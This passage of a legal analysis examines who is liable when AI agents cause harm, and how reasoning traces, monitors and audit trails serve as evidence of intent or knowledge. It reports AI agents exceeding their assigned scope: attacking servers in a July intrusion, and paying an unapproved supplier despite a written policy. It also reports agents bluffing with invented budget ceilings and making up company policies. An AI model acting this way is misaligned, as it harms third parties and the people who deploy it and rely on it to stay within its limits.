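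FTC chair Andrew Ferguson supported this view when he spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he described humanising language about these systems as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

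The objection has some merit, because phrases such as "the AI went rogue" direct the reader's attention to a machine instead of a manager. But calling the machine a tool does not settle which human is responsible, as Ferguson's own record shows. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency was stretching its powers by punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the order in 2025. The tool argument protected the maker in that case, but after the July intrusion he used it against companies whose own agents had caused the trouble.

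Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests dividing the blame by tracing an AI system's output to a series of human decisions: what to optimise for, how to train the model, how to deploy it and with what safeguards, what to ask of it, and how to supervise it afterwards. Each person's responsibility would depend on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. By that measure, the rental company, which chose to connect a general-purpose model to its bank account, would probably bear more of the blame for the payment than the developer. Hilbert acknowledges that how to divide responsibility when many people build one system is still an open problem.

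### What a trace can prove without a mind behind it

People who regard AI agents as products still have reasons to want the logs. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called AI agents "a product". Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research recommended there that the agents' chains of thought be preserved, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

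A trace can help prove a design defect. Ayres and Balkin propose duties that include building filters to catch harmful material, and a company will often reply that no filter could have caught the material in question. The purchasing agent's note makes that reply hard to defend. The note contained the unapproved supplier's name and a plain English description of the policy breach before the payment went out, so even a crude text filter could have held the payment for review. This argument requires only that the words were there in time for other software to act on them, whether or not the agent understood what it wrote.

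Older traces can show that a risk was foreseeable, while Tuesday's trace alone reveals very little about what anyone could have foreseen on Monday. Suppose the rental company's log covers 2,000 purchases since January, and in 60 of them the agent noted that the supplier was not on the list and paid anyway. A reasonable company would probably have found this 3% rate by checking a sample. The payment records alone would reveal the same 60 purchases, but the traces also show that the agent had access to the approved list each time, which points to a fault in the design or the permissions rather than a missing file.

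A trace may also help to establish what people told the system to do. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The instruction may have been ambiguous, the software may have made an error, or the agent may have followed instructions planted in a malicious web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The bill would be the same in each case, but the person at fault might be the user, the developer or the attacker. A trace that mentions the planted instructions, or shows that the system took "good" to mean "five-star", helps to tell these cases apart. The original prompt is better evidence of the user's words, but the trace can show how the system interpreted them, if it is accurate.

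### Laws and bills that leave out the AI's state of mind

California has already enacted part of this approach. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316), which the governor approved in October 2025, added a Civil Code section that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, supporters included the state's federation of labour unions, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted" and reports that some developers had attempted the defence.

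The section is narrow because, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it preserves every other affirmative defence, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The rental company could not defend itself by telling a jury that the agent picked the supplier on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have foreseen the purchase, or that the battery's manufacturer was mostly to blame. The foreseeability argument comes close to the forbidden one, but the company would have to discuss what a reasonable person could have predicted, and the 60 earlier traces would then be very awkward for the company.

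Members of Congress have proposed going further. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 bill from Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner that would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities violations involving AI. A defendant would have been liable unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations, but the bill never became law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims when they cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

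Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy are now proposing the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law discussed above. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill's separate tests for developers and operators. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against it. An operator, meaning the person or company running the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Murphy said that executives could face prison.

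The developer's test is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, because "should have known" is an objective standard. The operator's test is less clear. Roll Call had described the plan as liability for "reckless deployment", which means the user is the one being reckless. In the Taiwanese account, "reckless" describes the agent's behaviour, perhaps only because of the translation. If the bill's text reads that way, a court would have to decide what recklessness means in software, and the traces would again be used as evidence of it.

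*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. It was still a proposal on 10 October, when *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) compared it with a draft from Representative Lori Trahan. Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

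Supporters of human liability disagree about whether new laws are needed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety, and he argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws. Hawley evidently doubts that existing laws will reach AI companies.

### Offences that require intent

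If software has no intentions and nobody at the company had the required intent, nobody may be guilty of an offence that depends on intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being responsible under existing law.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined the same problem in *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper published in July 2025. The paper uses "liability gaps" to mean cases where no natural or legal person is liable for harm that an AI system causes. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The more independently a system acts, the harder it can be to find a human who had the necessary mental state, or even one whose conduct legally caused the harm. The paper raises the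 possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but makes no recommendation.

The gap does not protect people who deliberately use an agent to commit a crime. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that existing hacking law reaches beyond such cases. Besides the Morris case, it cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), where a remote software update caused damage the manufacturer did not intend. A federal court in Georgia found that the claimant had adequately alleged intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling helps establish intent when a company deliberately accessed the computer and only the damage was accidental, as when Porsche sent its update to the cars. It helps much less in a case like the July intrusion, where the agents chose the target themselves.

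Jurors can also find a culpable state of mind in how people designed a product. Hilbert points to *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, in which a jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The claims concerned beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and failures of age verification. The plaintiff did not have to show that a recommendation algorithm intended harm. But staff had chosen those features, whereas an unexpected break-in by an AI agent leaves much less evidence of a deliberate human choice.

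For the remaining cases, the usual answer is to impose new duties on people. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the September hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law. Roll Call reports that he recommended basing civil accountability on state tort law and the FTC's powers, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Strict liability would also address that concern.

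Britain has taken this approach with self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed recommendations from the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Instead, the Act makes an authorised company, which can fix the problem, answerable to a regulator, and no one needs to decide what the car intended.

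These replies largely close the gap in compensation, at least if legislatures act, but they do not fully close the gap in punishment. Ayres and Balkin would apply a standard of reasonableness to AI even where the law now requires purpose or knowledge. A judge could not simply read that standard into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. Hawley and Murphy want Congress to make the change, but only for hacking. Where no legislature has done so, a defender of this view has to accept that some harmful events are not crimes, because no person did anything criminal.

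### Agents that did not do as they were told

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Together with his remark about tools, this suggests that the records will show machines carrying out human instructions. But in the July traces, agents often noted that the attack was outside their assignment and continued anyway.

Unlike a reasoning trace, an audit trail records human decisions. Zweifel-Keegan concludes from Ferguson's remarks that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits the system enforced. In the July case, such a log would include OpenAI's decision to run the agents without some of its usual safeguards, and nothing the agents wrote would alter that fact.

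Ferguson's conclusion also applies when the tool acts against instructions. The Restatement's rule expressly covers malfunctions that nobody anticipated, and product liability exists largely because products do things their makers did not want. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a rogue agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope, and an engineer would recognise that as a design problem.

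A more ambitious reply is that the agents were doing as they were told after all, because people had set their goal. Hilbert's theory supports this, since he attributes every output to earlier human choices. But in this broad sense software always does as it is told, so the reply applies equally to a company that ordered a break-in and one that tried to prevent it. Hilbert distinguishes between them by asking how specific the intention was and how foreseeable the result was. A trace that records a disregarded instruction is relevant to both questions.

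That could matter a good deal to the rental company. If the renter sued both the company and the developer, the company's lawyers would want the jury to see the purchasing agent's note, because it shows that the company had a sensible policy and that the model read it but didn't follow it. The developer's lawyers would reply that the company could have blocked payments to unlisted suppliers but chose to rely on a written policy.

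## The view that an agent's recorded purpose can count as intent

In that dispute, both sides would use the purchasing agent's note as evidence about what people had done. On Gervais and Nay's view, the renter's lawyers could also argue that the agent's purchase was intentional. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of what goes on in someone's mind, so a court can apply the word to an AI agent's conduct when that serves the purpose of a particular legal rule.

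### Intent as a legal tool

According to Gervais and Nay, contract law uses intent to separate binding promises from jokes and small talk, criminal law uses it to grade blame, and tort law uses it to identify conduct that justifies wider liability and punitive damages. Courts can often make these distinctions without establishing what anyone actually thought. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a template statute on electronic contracts, recognises contracts that an "electronic agent" makes without any human reviewing them. The order can therefore bind the rental company even though nobody there intended to buy those particular batteries from that particular supplier. Gervais and Nay find the necessary intention in the company's decision to deploy the software.

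They separate status from attribution. Status concerns whether an AI system should be a legal person that can own property, sue and be sued. They say it should not, partly because nobody could meaningfully fine it or collect damages from it. Attribution concerns whether a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional and which person or company should answer for it. The answer can vary by legal rule, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a tort claim but not in a criminal case.

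That flexibility would cause trouble under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where the same words define both a crime and a victim's civil claim. Courts normally give a statute's words the same meaning in both settings, so a judge who held in a civil suit that OpenAI's agents "intentionally" accessed Hugging Face's servers would find it hard to rule otherwise in a prosecution. Gervais and Nay would dislike that result, because they write that in criminal law the temptation to attribute intent directly to the AI "should be resisted", since punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. They would ask instead whether the people who deployed the system consciously disregarded a serious risk, which is close to Ayres and Balkin's position.

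### Five factors, and where the trace comes in

For other cases, Gervais and Nay propose five factors.

| Factor | What favours treating the conduct as intentional | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means without real-time human control | It chose the supplier |
| Goal persistence | The system adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective | It turned to an unlisted supplier when approved ones were too slow |
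| Inducement of reliance | The design predictably wins people's trust or emotional engagement | The renter never dealt with it |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the system acted, even its designers | This depends on what is left in the log |
| Deployment context | The system works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | It bought safety-critical parts |

The trace is most useful as evidence of persistence. The payment record shows only that the company bought batteries from an unlisted supplier. The note also records that the agent had considered the approved suppliers, found that they could not deliver before Friday and changed its approach.

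Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a defendant that controlled a system but cannot reconstruct what it did. A company that produces a clear reasoning trace may avoid that inference, but the trace also gives the claimant evidence of purpose.

Gervais and Nay give the factors no weights, which makes results hard to predict. The last three also have little to do with purpose. Opacity makes intent harder to prove, so it is strange to count it as a reason to find intent. Gervais and Nay would reply that the factors justify attributing intent and do not detect a mental state. But if the problem is that claimants cannot get proof, a court could shift the burden of proof to the company without calling anything intentional.

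### Two experiments on AI agents

The fifty server-building trials described earlier tested the agent's persistence. The faults were missing software packages, file-permission errors, network port conflicts and a configuration file that became corrupted partway through, and their order and severity varied at random. Gervais and Nay recorded how many approaches the agent tried, how often it succeeded, how long it kept going, how often it mentioned an earlier failure when it changed its plan, and how often it drifted to a different objective.

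The agent never drifted from its task to an easier one. When it gave up, it wrote that the environment had made the task impossible. It rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault were active than when the faults were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that small repairs were hopeless with all four active, so the agent abandoned the failing tools and started again, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials that counted as giving up, it had written complete code that the broken environment could not run. Gervais and Nay compare these trials to attempted crimes, where a person can intend something that circumstances make impossible.

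The logged reasoning matters more for some of these results than for others. The code itself showed that the agent was still trying to build a server. But without the log, a change of plan can look the same whether the agent is responding to a failure or trying things at random. The agent's written references to earlier failures help to tell the two apart.

In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, maximise flexibility and get access to the source code, while the seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a contract template or a negotiating playbook. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the agents came up with terms that nobody had suggested to them. They also bluffed, inventing budget ceilings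 and claiming cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions.

Forkast, a news site, describes similar behaviour in a May 2026 study from New York University, in which agents misrepresented product defects and made up company policies without human instruction. Forkast says the reasoning traces revealed that the agents were "developing internal intent". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a trace. In the licence negotiations, a reader could catch the false budget ceiling without a trace, by comparing it with the buyer's instructions. A trace would help the reader judge whether the agent had misunderstood its budget or was bluffing, because a note such as "claim a ceiling of $50,000 to bring the price down" would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

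Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they worked in controlled environments, tested only selected features of agency and cannot generalize to all AI systems. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but an opposing expert would probably cite it as a reason to check the results. A more important limit is that the server task, as they describe it, gave the agent no rule to break. The purchasing agent and the agents in the July intrusion faced a conflict between finishing the job and staying within limits, and the fifty trials reveal little about how an agent handles such a conflict.

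### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a framework with a similar aim but more emphasis on evidence. It would keep the usual requirements of fault, but courts could use an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety design for care. The fault would always belong to the people behind the system.

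To assess intent, they would look at what people built the system to do, as shown by its reward function (the scoring rule used in training) or the data a company used to adapt it. A reward for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer specifically intended infringement. A broader goal, such as maximising user engagement "at all costs", might show only recklessness or negligence. This approach works best for systems with a narrow purpose. The purchasing agent ran on a general-purpose model, and the model's training goals would reveal very little about why the agent bought those batteries. The rental company's instructions would be better evidence.

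Reasoning traces are relevant mainly as evidence of foresight. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable if the system had logged a prediction of it, just as a drug company cannot deny responsibility for a side effect that appeared in its clinical data. The comparison works best for warnings logged well before the harm, such as the purchasing agent's 60 earlier notes.

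Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge embedded in the training data, on the principle that a developer who trains a system on descriptions of a risk cannot claim ignorance of it. This principle is too broad. A model trained on much of the internet has probably processed descriptions of most of the ways batteries, medicines and markets can go wrong, so its developer would be treated as having foreseen nearly everything. Mukherjee and Chang leave the courts to set the limits.

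Mukherjee and Chang assess care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If the chance of a serious fire was 1 in 500 and the loss would be $2 million, the expected loss was $4,000, so a payment block that cost $1,000 would have been worth installing. They suggest that a system's own predictions can supply the probability and the loss. That is sensible for a tested risk model, but not for a figure that a language model writes in passing, because that figure is not a measurement.

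They also propose a graph of the causal links among developers, deployers, users and AI systems, so that a court can divide the fault among them. The claimant must still prove causation and damages separately.

### Ashton's definitions of intent for algorithms

An engineer who wanted to check whether a program intended something would need a more precise definition than either proposal offers. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, builds one mostly from English criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

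- It could have chosen a different action.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result or, by its own estimate, some other available action was less likely to cause it.

A result can be intended even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit. Any step necessary to an intended result is also intended. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. Exposure was his goal, but he still intended to corrupt a public official.

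For Ashton, oblique intent covers side effects that the actor believes are almost certain to follow from either the action or the success of the plan. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding. Planting it is not almost certain to kill the passengers, but their deaths are almost certain if the plan succeeds, so they count as obliquely intended. The closest American equivalent is knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

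Under these definitions, the purchasing agent directly intended to pay an unlisted supplier, because it aimed to get stock before Friday and no approved supplier could deliver by then. It did not obliquely intend the fire, since neither the payment nor the delivery made a fire almost certain.

The second half of the fourth condition removes the distinction between purpose and recklessness. If the agent foresaw any chance of a fire, it would have *directly* intended the fire, because waiting for an approved supplier would have been less likely to cause one. By the same logic, a van driver who knowingly takes a faster but slightly more dangerous road intends to crash. Ashton considers whether the condition is too strong and defends it as reflecting what courts do when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking. Ashton's example is a person who aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires.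 That example is convincing because the harm is so likely, so it does not show that the van driver intends to crash.

Ashton's definitions depend on the algorithm's own estimates and do not require a reasoning trace. Ashton considers it an advantage of software that investigators can look inside and find these estimates. They can do so when a program stores explicit probabilities, but Ashton notes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Language models also have no stored list of forecasts for an expert to inspect, so lawyers will be tempted to treat the trace as if it were such a list.

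### Scoring intention by comparing policies

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do not look for an aim inside the system. They compare what an agent does with what it could have done. They represent the agent as a policy, a rule that fixes its action in every situation, and calculate three probabilities for the event under investigation. *P*max is the probability under the policy most likely to bring the event about, *P*min is the probability under the policy least likely to do so, and *P*agent is the probability under the agent's actual policy. These give two measures:

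scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention quotient = (*P*agent − *P*min) ÷ (*P*max − *P*min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could affect the outcome. The intention quotient measures how close the agent came to doing everything possible to cause the event. Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a scope of at least 0.5 in their case study before drawing any conclusion. They treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

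In this example, the event is the arrival of untested batteries at the rental company, and the figures are invented. Just before the payment, an agent determined to get untested batteries could order from several unlisted suppliers and would succeed 90% of the time. An agent determined to avoid them would still receive them 10% of the time, because approved suppliers occasionally send substitutes. The actual agent's policy leads to untested batteries 74% of the time. The scope of agency is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the intention quotient is (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.80. Both are above the thresholds, so there is evidence of intention.

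The analyst could also include the moment just after the payment, when it is usually too late to cancel. At that moment, *P*max is 0.95, *P*min is 0.85 and *P*agent is 0.94, which gives a quotient of 0.90 but a scope of only 0.10. The method combines the two moments by averaging their quotients, weighted by scope, which gives (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.81. The average scope is 0.45, just below the threshold, so the finding becomes inconclusive even though the agent's decision to pay has not changed. The result therefore depends partly on which moments the analyst includes.

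When a result is inconclusive, researchers using the method analyze variations on the original situation. In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because the car could do little to change the outcome. The researchers varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck. After they added 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which was evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. A second driving program scored 0.14 in the same scenario, which was evidence against intention. A third stayed at about 0.53 even with 100 scenarios, and its result remained inconclusive.

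The method needs an accurate model of everything relevant in the environment. The simulated street alone had about 120,000 possible states, and nobody has a comparable model of the open internet that the July agents reached. The method also has no access to the agent's beliefs, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) adds that an agent acting at random could get a high score by chance. An agent that pursues the event may also score below the maximum because its training ended early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment.

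In the battery example, a score of 0.80 also does not distinguish an agent that sought untested batteries from one that only wanted quick delivery. An investigator could test this by rerunning the purchase with an approved supplier able to deliver on Wednesday. If the agent switched to that supplier, it had chosen the unlisted one only to get stock in time.

### Does persistence show purpose?

Developers train AI agents to finish tasks, so an agent that finishes a task despite obstacles may show only that the training worked. A heat-seeking missile also corrects its course to stay on target, but few people would say that it intends anything.

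Gervais and Nay reply that the source of the purpose does not matter legally. A corporation's intent also comes from the people who run it, and courts still hold the corporation responsible for it. This is a fair answer to the claim that only original, human-like intentions can count, but it does not show why a court needs the agent's intent.

Animals pursue goals and adapt to obstacles, but the law has generally held their owners and keepers liable rather than attributing intent to the animals. Gervais and Nay think the comparison supports their approach, because people design an AI system's objectives but not a dog's. But the comparison supports the rival view at least as well. Marjorie Knoller's murder case depended on what she knew about her dogs, and the court did not need to decide what the dogs intended.

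An agent's persistence is better evidence of what the people in charge should have expected. The July agents kept trying to pass ExploitGym and changed only their methods, much as the agent in the server trials did. Gervais and Nay argue that as such findings accumulate, companies that deploy agents in risky settings will find it harder to call the results accidental. They add that a company that deliberately avoids testing an agent under stress may be wilfully blind. Both points are persuasive, and neither depends on the agent having intent.

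### Does calling it intent move the blame?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's complaint about humanising language applies to this view, because the company may seem less responsible if a court says the agent intended the harm.

Gervais and Nay answer that blame is more likely to disappear if courts treat an agent's behaviour as legally meaningless, because everyone involved can then point to the system's autonomy. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended. The Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expressive conduct, not the act of a separate wrongdoer, so the company could not rely on the federal immunity for other people's content. Mukherjee and Chang similarly distinguish an "opaque" legal fiction, such as corporate personhood, which can hide the people behind it, from a "permeable" one, which lets a court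 look through the machine to human choices.

That is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will become legal persons and take the blame. But a company could accept that its agent acted intentionally and still argue that the agent acted outside its job. Gervais and Nay reply that a broad instruction gives an agent a broad job, so an agent told to "negotiate the best available terms" is usually still doing its job when it does something surprising to get them. The rental company's argument is stronger than most because it gave its agent a written limit.

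Insurance could also be a problem for claimants. Liability policies commonly exclude injury that the insured expected or intended. The exclusion probably would not affect the renter, since even on this view the agent intended a purchase, not a burn. But if a court attributed an intentional break-in to a small company, its insurer might refuse to pay, and the victim could win the case but collect little.

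### Two agents with the same actions

Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, is a good test of whether a reasoning trace provides evidence of intent that behaviour alone does not. Ashton describes it as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts, to mislead the market about supply or demand. Traders cancel orders all the time, and this intent is what makes spoofing an offence.

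Suppose two firms give their trading agents the same instructions. Each agent offers 50,000 shares for sale, cancels two seconds later when the price dips, and buys 2,000 shares at the lower price. The first agent's trace reads: "A large sell order will push the price down. Cancel before it fills, then buy." The second agent's trace reads: "Reduce the holding. The price is now below our limit, so cancel. At this price it is better to buy." The exchange's records for the two agents are identical, and only the traces suggest that the first was spoofing.

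In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman distinguishes a record of what an agent was told, what it was authorised to do and what it did from a trustworthy record of why it did it. The technology for the first kind of record is well advanced, but Hoffman doubts that the second kind exists for most of today's models. Two firms could have perfect records of the first kind and still be unable to show that their agents had acted for different reasons.

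An investigator could rerun both agents in a simulated market where the price does not fall after the sell order. If the second agent leaves its order open and the first cancels anyway, they were following different policies all along. An analyst using the policy-comparison method might have found this without reading a trace, but would have had to pick the right variation from many, whereas the first agent's trace shows which one to test. The trace is even more valuable if the firm has retired the model or nobody can reconstruct the market.

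Now suppose that the two agents behave alike in every rerun, and both cancel their orders whether or not the price moves. The second trace then describes its agent's behaviour poorly, and it would be hard to justify penalising only one firm because of the wording. On the functional theory, the two agents should count as having the same intent. That seems right, because otherwise a firm could escape liability by training its agent to write "reduce the holding" while the agent kept spoofing. A trace is therefore evidence of intent in this functional sense, but it is not the intent itself.

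Reruns are less helpful when two cases differ in what the agent had registered on one occasion. For example, two purchasing agents might pay the same supplier, which is not on the approved list. One writes "not on the approved list", while the other misreads the list and writes "approved supplier". The first payment resembles a knowing breach of policy and the second an honest mistake. If the misreading was a one-off, reruns may never reproduce it, and the trace may be the only sign that it happened. But an agent that had read the list correctly could also have written "approved supplier".

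## The view that traces matter as proof of what people knew or ignored

If the renter offers the purchasing agent's note to prove what people at the company knew, it matters less whether the agent had really read the list. If the operations manager read "not on the approved list" on Wednesday morning, the day after the payment, she had a reason to check the batteries, even if the model had produced the words by accident. On this view, a trace or a monitor's flag is a document like a customer complaint or an inspector's letter, and the court has to find out who received it and what they did next.

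The approach appeals to claimants because it requires no theory of machine minds and no new statute. In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and punitive damages on whether a company "knew the danger and shipped anyway". They overstate the role of knowledge in strict liability, but they describe well what lawyers look for in a company's files.

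### Reading, receiving, storing and switching off

What a claimant can prove depends mainly on how close the text came to a human reader.

| Before the fire | Mental state this can support |
|---|---|
| A manager read the trace | Knowledge of the facts in it; recklessness about a fire if she saw the danger and did nothing |
| A manager received an alert | Notice, and therefore negligence; knowledge or recklessness if she opened and understood it |
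| The company stored the log and nobody read it | Negligence; wilful blindness if someone avoided the log because of what they expected to find |
| The company switched logging off | Anything from no fault to wilful blindness, depending on the reason |

A manager who read the note on Wednesday cannot have knowingly approved Tuesday's payment. But she could still have refused the batteries, which were due on Thursday, and the company went on renting out bicycles for six weeks. She had read the note by the time of those later decisions, though she would have learned from it only the supplier's status, since it doesn't mention fire. She may have honestly disbelieved it. If the agent had wrongly reported approved suppliers as unlisted all spring, a jury might accept that she took the note for another mistake.

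An alert in the manager's inbox is weaker evidence of what she knew than a trace she has read. It may be enough for negligence if handling such alerts was her job. Recklessness and knowledge require actual awareness, so the renter's lawyers would want records of whether she opened the email, and any reply she sent. A reply can help either side. OpenAI's responders investigated the 27 June alert and decided that the evaluation could continue, which shows that they knew about the agents' activity but did not think it called for a halt.

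If nobody read the log, the claim is usually that somebody should have known what was in it. Failure-First, a research project that studies how AI systems fail, argues this in a draft memo on several countries' laws. In New South Wales, for example, a risk is foreseeable if the defendant knew or ought to have known of it. Failure-First suggests that a deployer may fail that test if its AI agents routinely record hazards and it never reviews the records. The project also cites the EU's AI Act, which requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in line with the instructions for use. It infers that this duty extends to traces that reveal a malfunction, though the provision does not mention traces.

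If the rental company used a commercial model with summaries switched off, it held at most an encrypted block, and it cannot have neglected a log it was unable to read. The developer might have been able to read the text. Failure-First argues that a developer may have to warn its customers if it learns from hidden traces that its model often notes a hazard and carries on. That is persuasive if the developer has studied the traces, but a developer that has only processed them along with everyone else's is in much the same position as a deployer with an unread log.

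When a company switches off logging, there is no trace to examine, so the evidence is the decision to switch it off. One rental company might turn summaries off in January, before anything had gone wrong, to protect customers' personal data. Another might turn them off in May, after the manager had seen two purchases from unlisted suppliers and written to a colleague, "I'd rather not have these in writing." The same text is missing in both cases, but the first company may have done nothing wrong, while the second has supplied good evidence of wilful blindness.

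### The test in Global-Tech v. SEB

The Supreme Court's leading decision on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), concerned SEB's American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. A manufacturer called Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied it for the American market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's product, and he missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha said that it had not known about the patent either, but the Court held that a jury could find it wilfully blind.

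Under the decision, a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected the lower court's looser standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", to keep wilful blindness distinct from recklessness and negligence.

Pentalpha commissioned a search but withheld the fact that would have made it work, which goes further than failing to look. A manager would come close to this if she hired an auditor to examine the purchasing agent's payments but told the auditor not to look at the traces.

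Failure-First thinks the test could reach much further, to deployers that never review their traces. In 8 of 36 traces from one of its experiments, a model identified a specific hazard, such as high wind, and went ahead with the dangerous task. In all eight, the model added a condition about watching the hazard that it had no means of carrying out. In the memo, Failure-First argues that a deployer may meet both requirements if it "knows (or should know)" that AI systems behave this way and chooses not to read its traces.

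This argument goes too far on the first requirement, because *Global-Tech* depends on what the defendant actually believed, and "should know" is a negligence standard. A manager who has never heard of the research has no belief about it. Even if she had read it, a 22% rate in one small experiment would hardly convince her that a particular purchase was probably unsafe.

The second requirement is also hard to meet, because companies routinely store many logs that nobody opens until something breaks. A claimant would need evidence that the manager deliberately avoided this log, for example that she turned down a proposal to review it because of what it might contain.

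The *Model Penal Code* test is easier for prosecutors to meet because they must prove awareness of a high probability, but not any act of avoidance. However, the rule concerns knowledge of "a particular fact", and it is not obvious which fact that should be when a monitor produces hundreds of flags.

### Eight hundred flags a month

All the numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent carries out 200,000 tasks a month. A monitor flags 800 of them, and 40 of those flags are real, meaning that the agent did something it should not have done. Reviewing a flag costs $15 of staff time, so reviewing them all costs $12,000. Each real case has a 5% chance of causing a $50,000 loss if nobody steps in. The expected loss is therefore:

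40 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $100,000 a month

Under Learned Hand's formula, a company that leaves the flags unread looks negligent, because it has saved $12,000 by accepting an expected loss of $100,000. Review pays for itself if it prevents more than 12% of that loss. It could prevent less than that if reviewers reach each flag a week late, when the money has gone. A reasonable company would then spend the $12,000 on automatic holds instead.

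The same arithmetic gives a defendant a respectable explanation for reading only the traces its monitor flags. Reading all 200,000 traces at $15 each would cost $3 million a month. Even if the monitor missed ten real cases for every one it caught, those 400 missed cases would add only $1 million to the expected loss. Jurors may not reason this way, particularly if the loss is a renter's burns rather than money.

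Knowledge is harder to prove than negligence, as the probabilities show.

| Possible fact | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given flag is real | 5% |
| A given flag leads to a loss | 0.25% |
| At least one of the month's flags is real | Practically certain |
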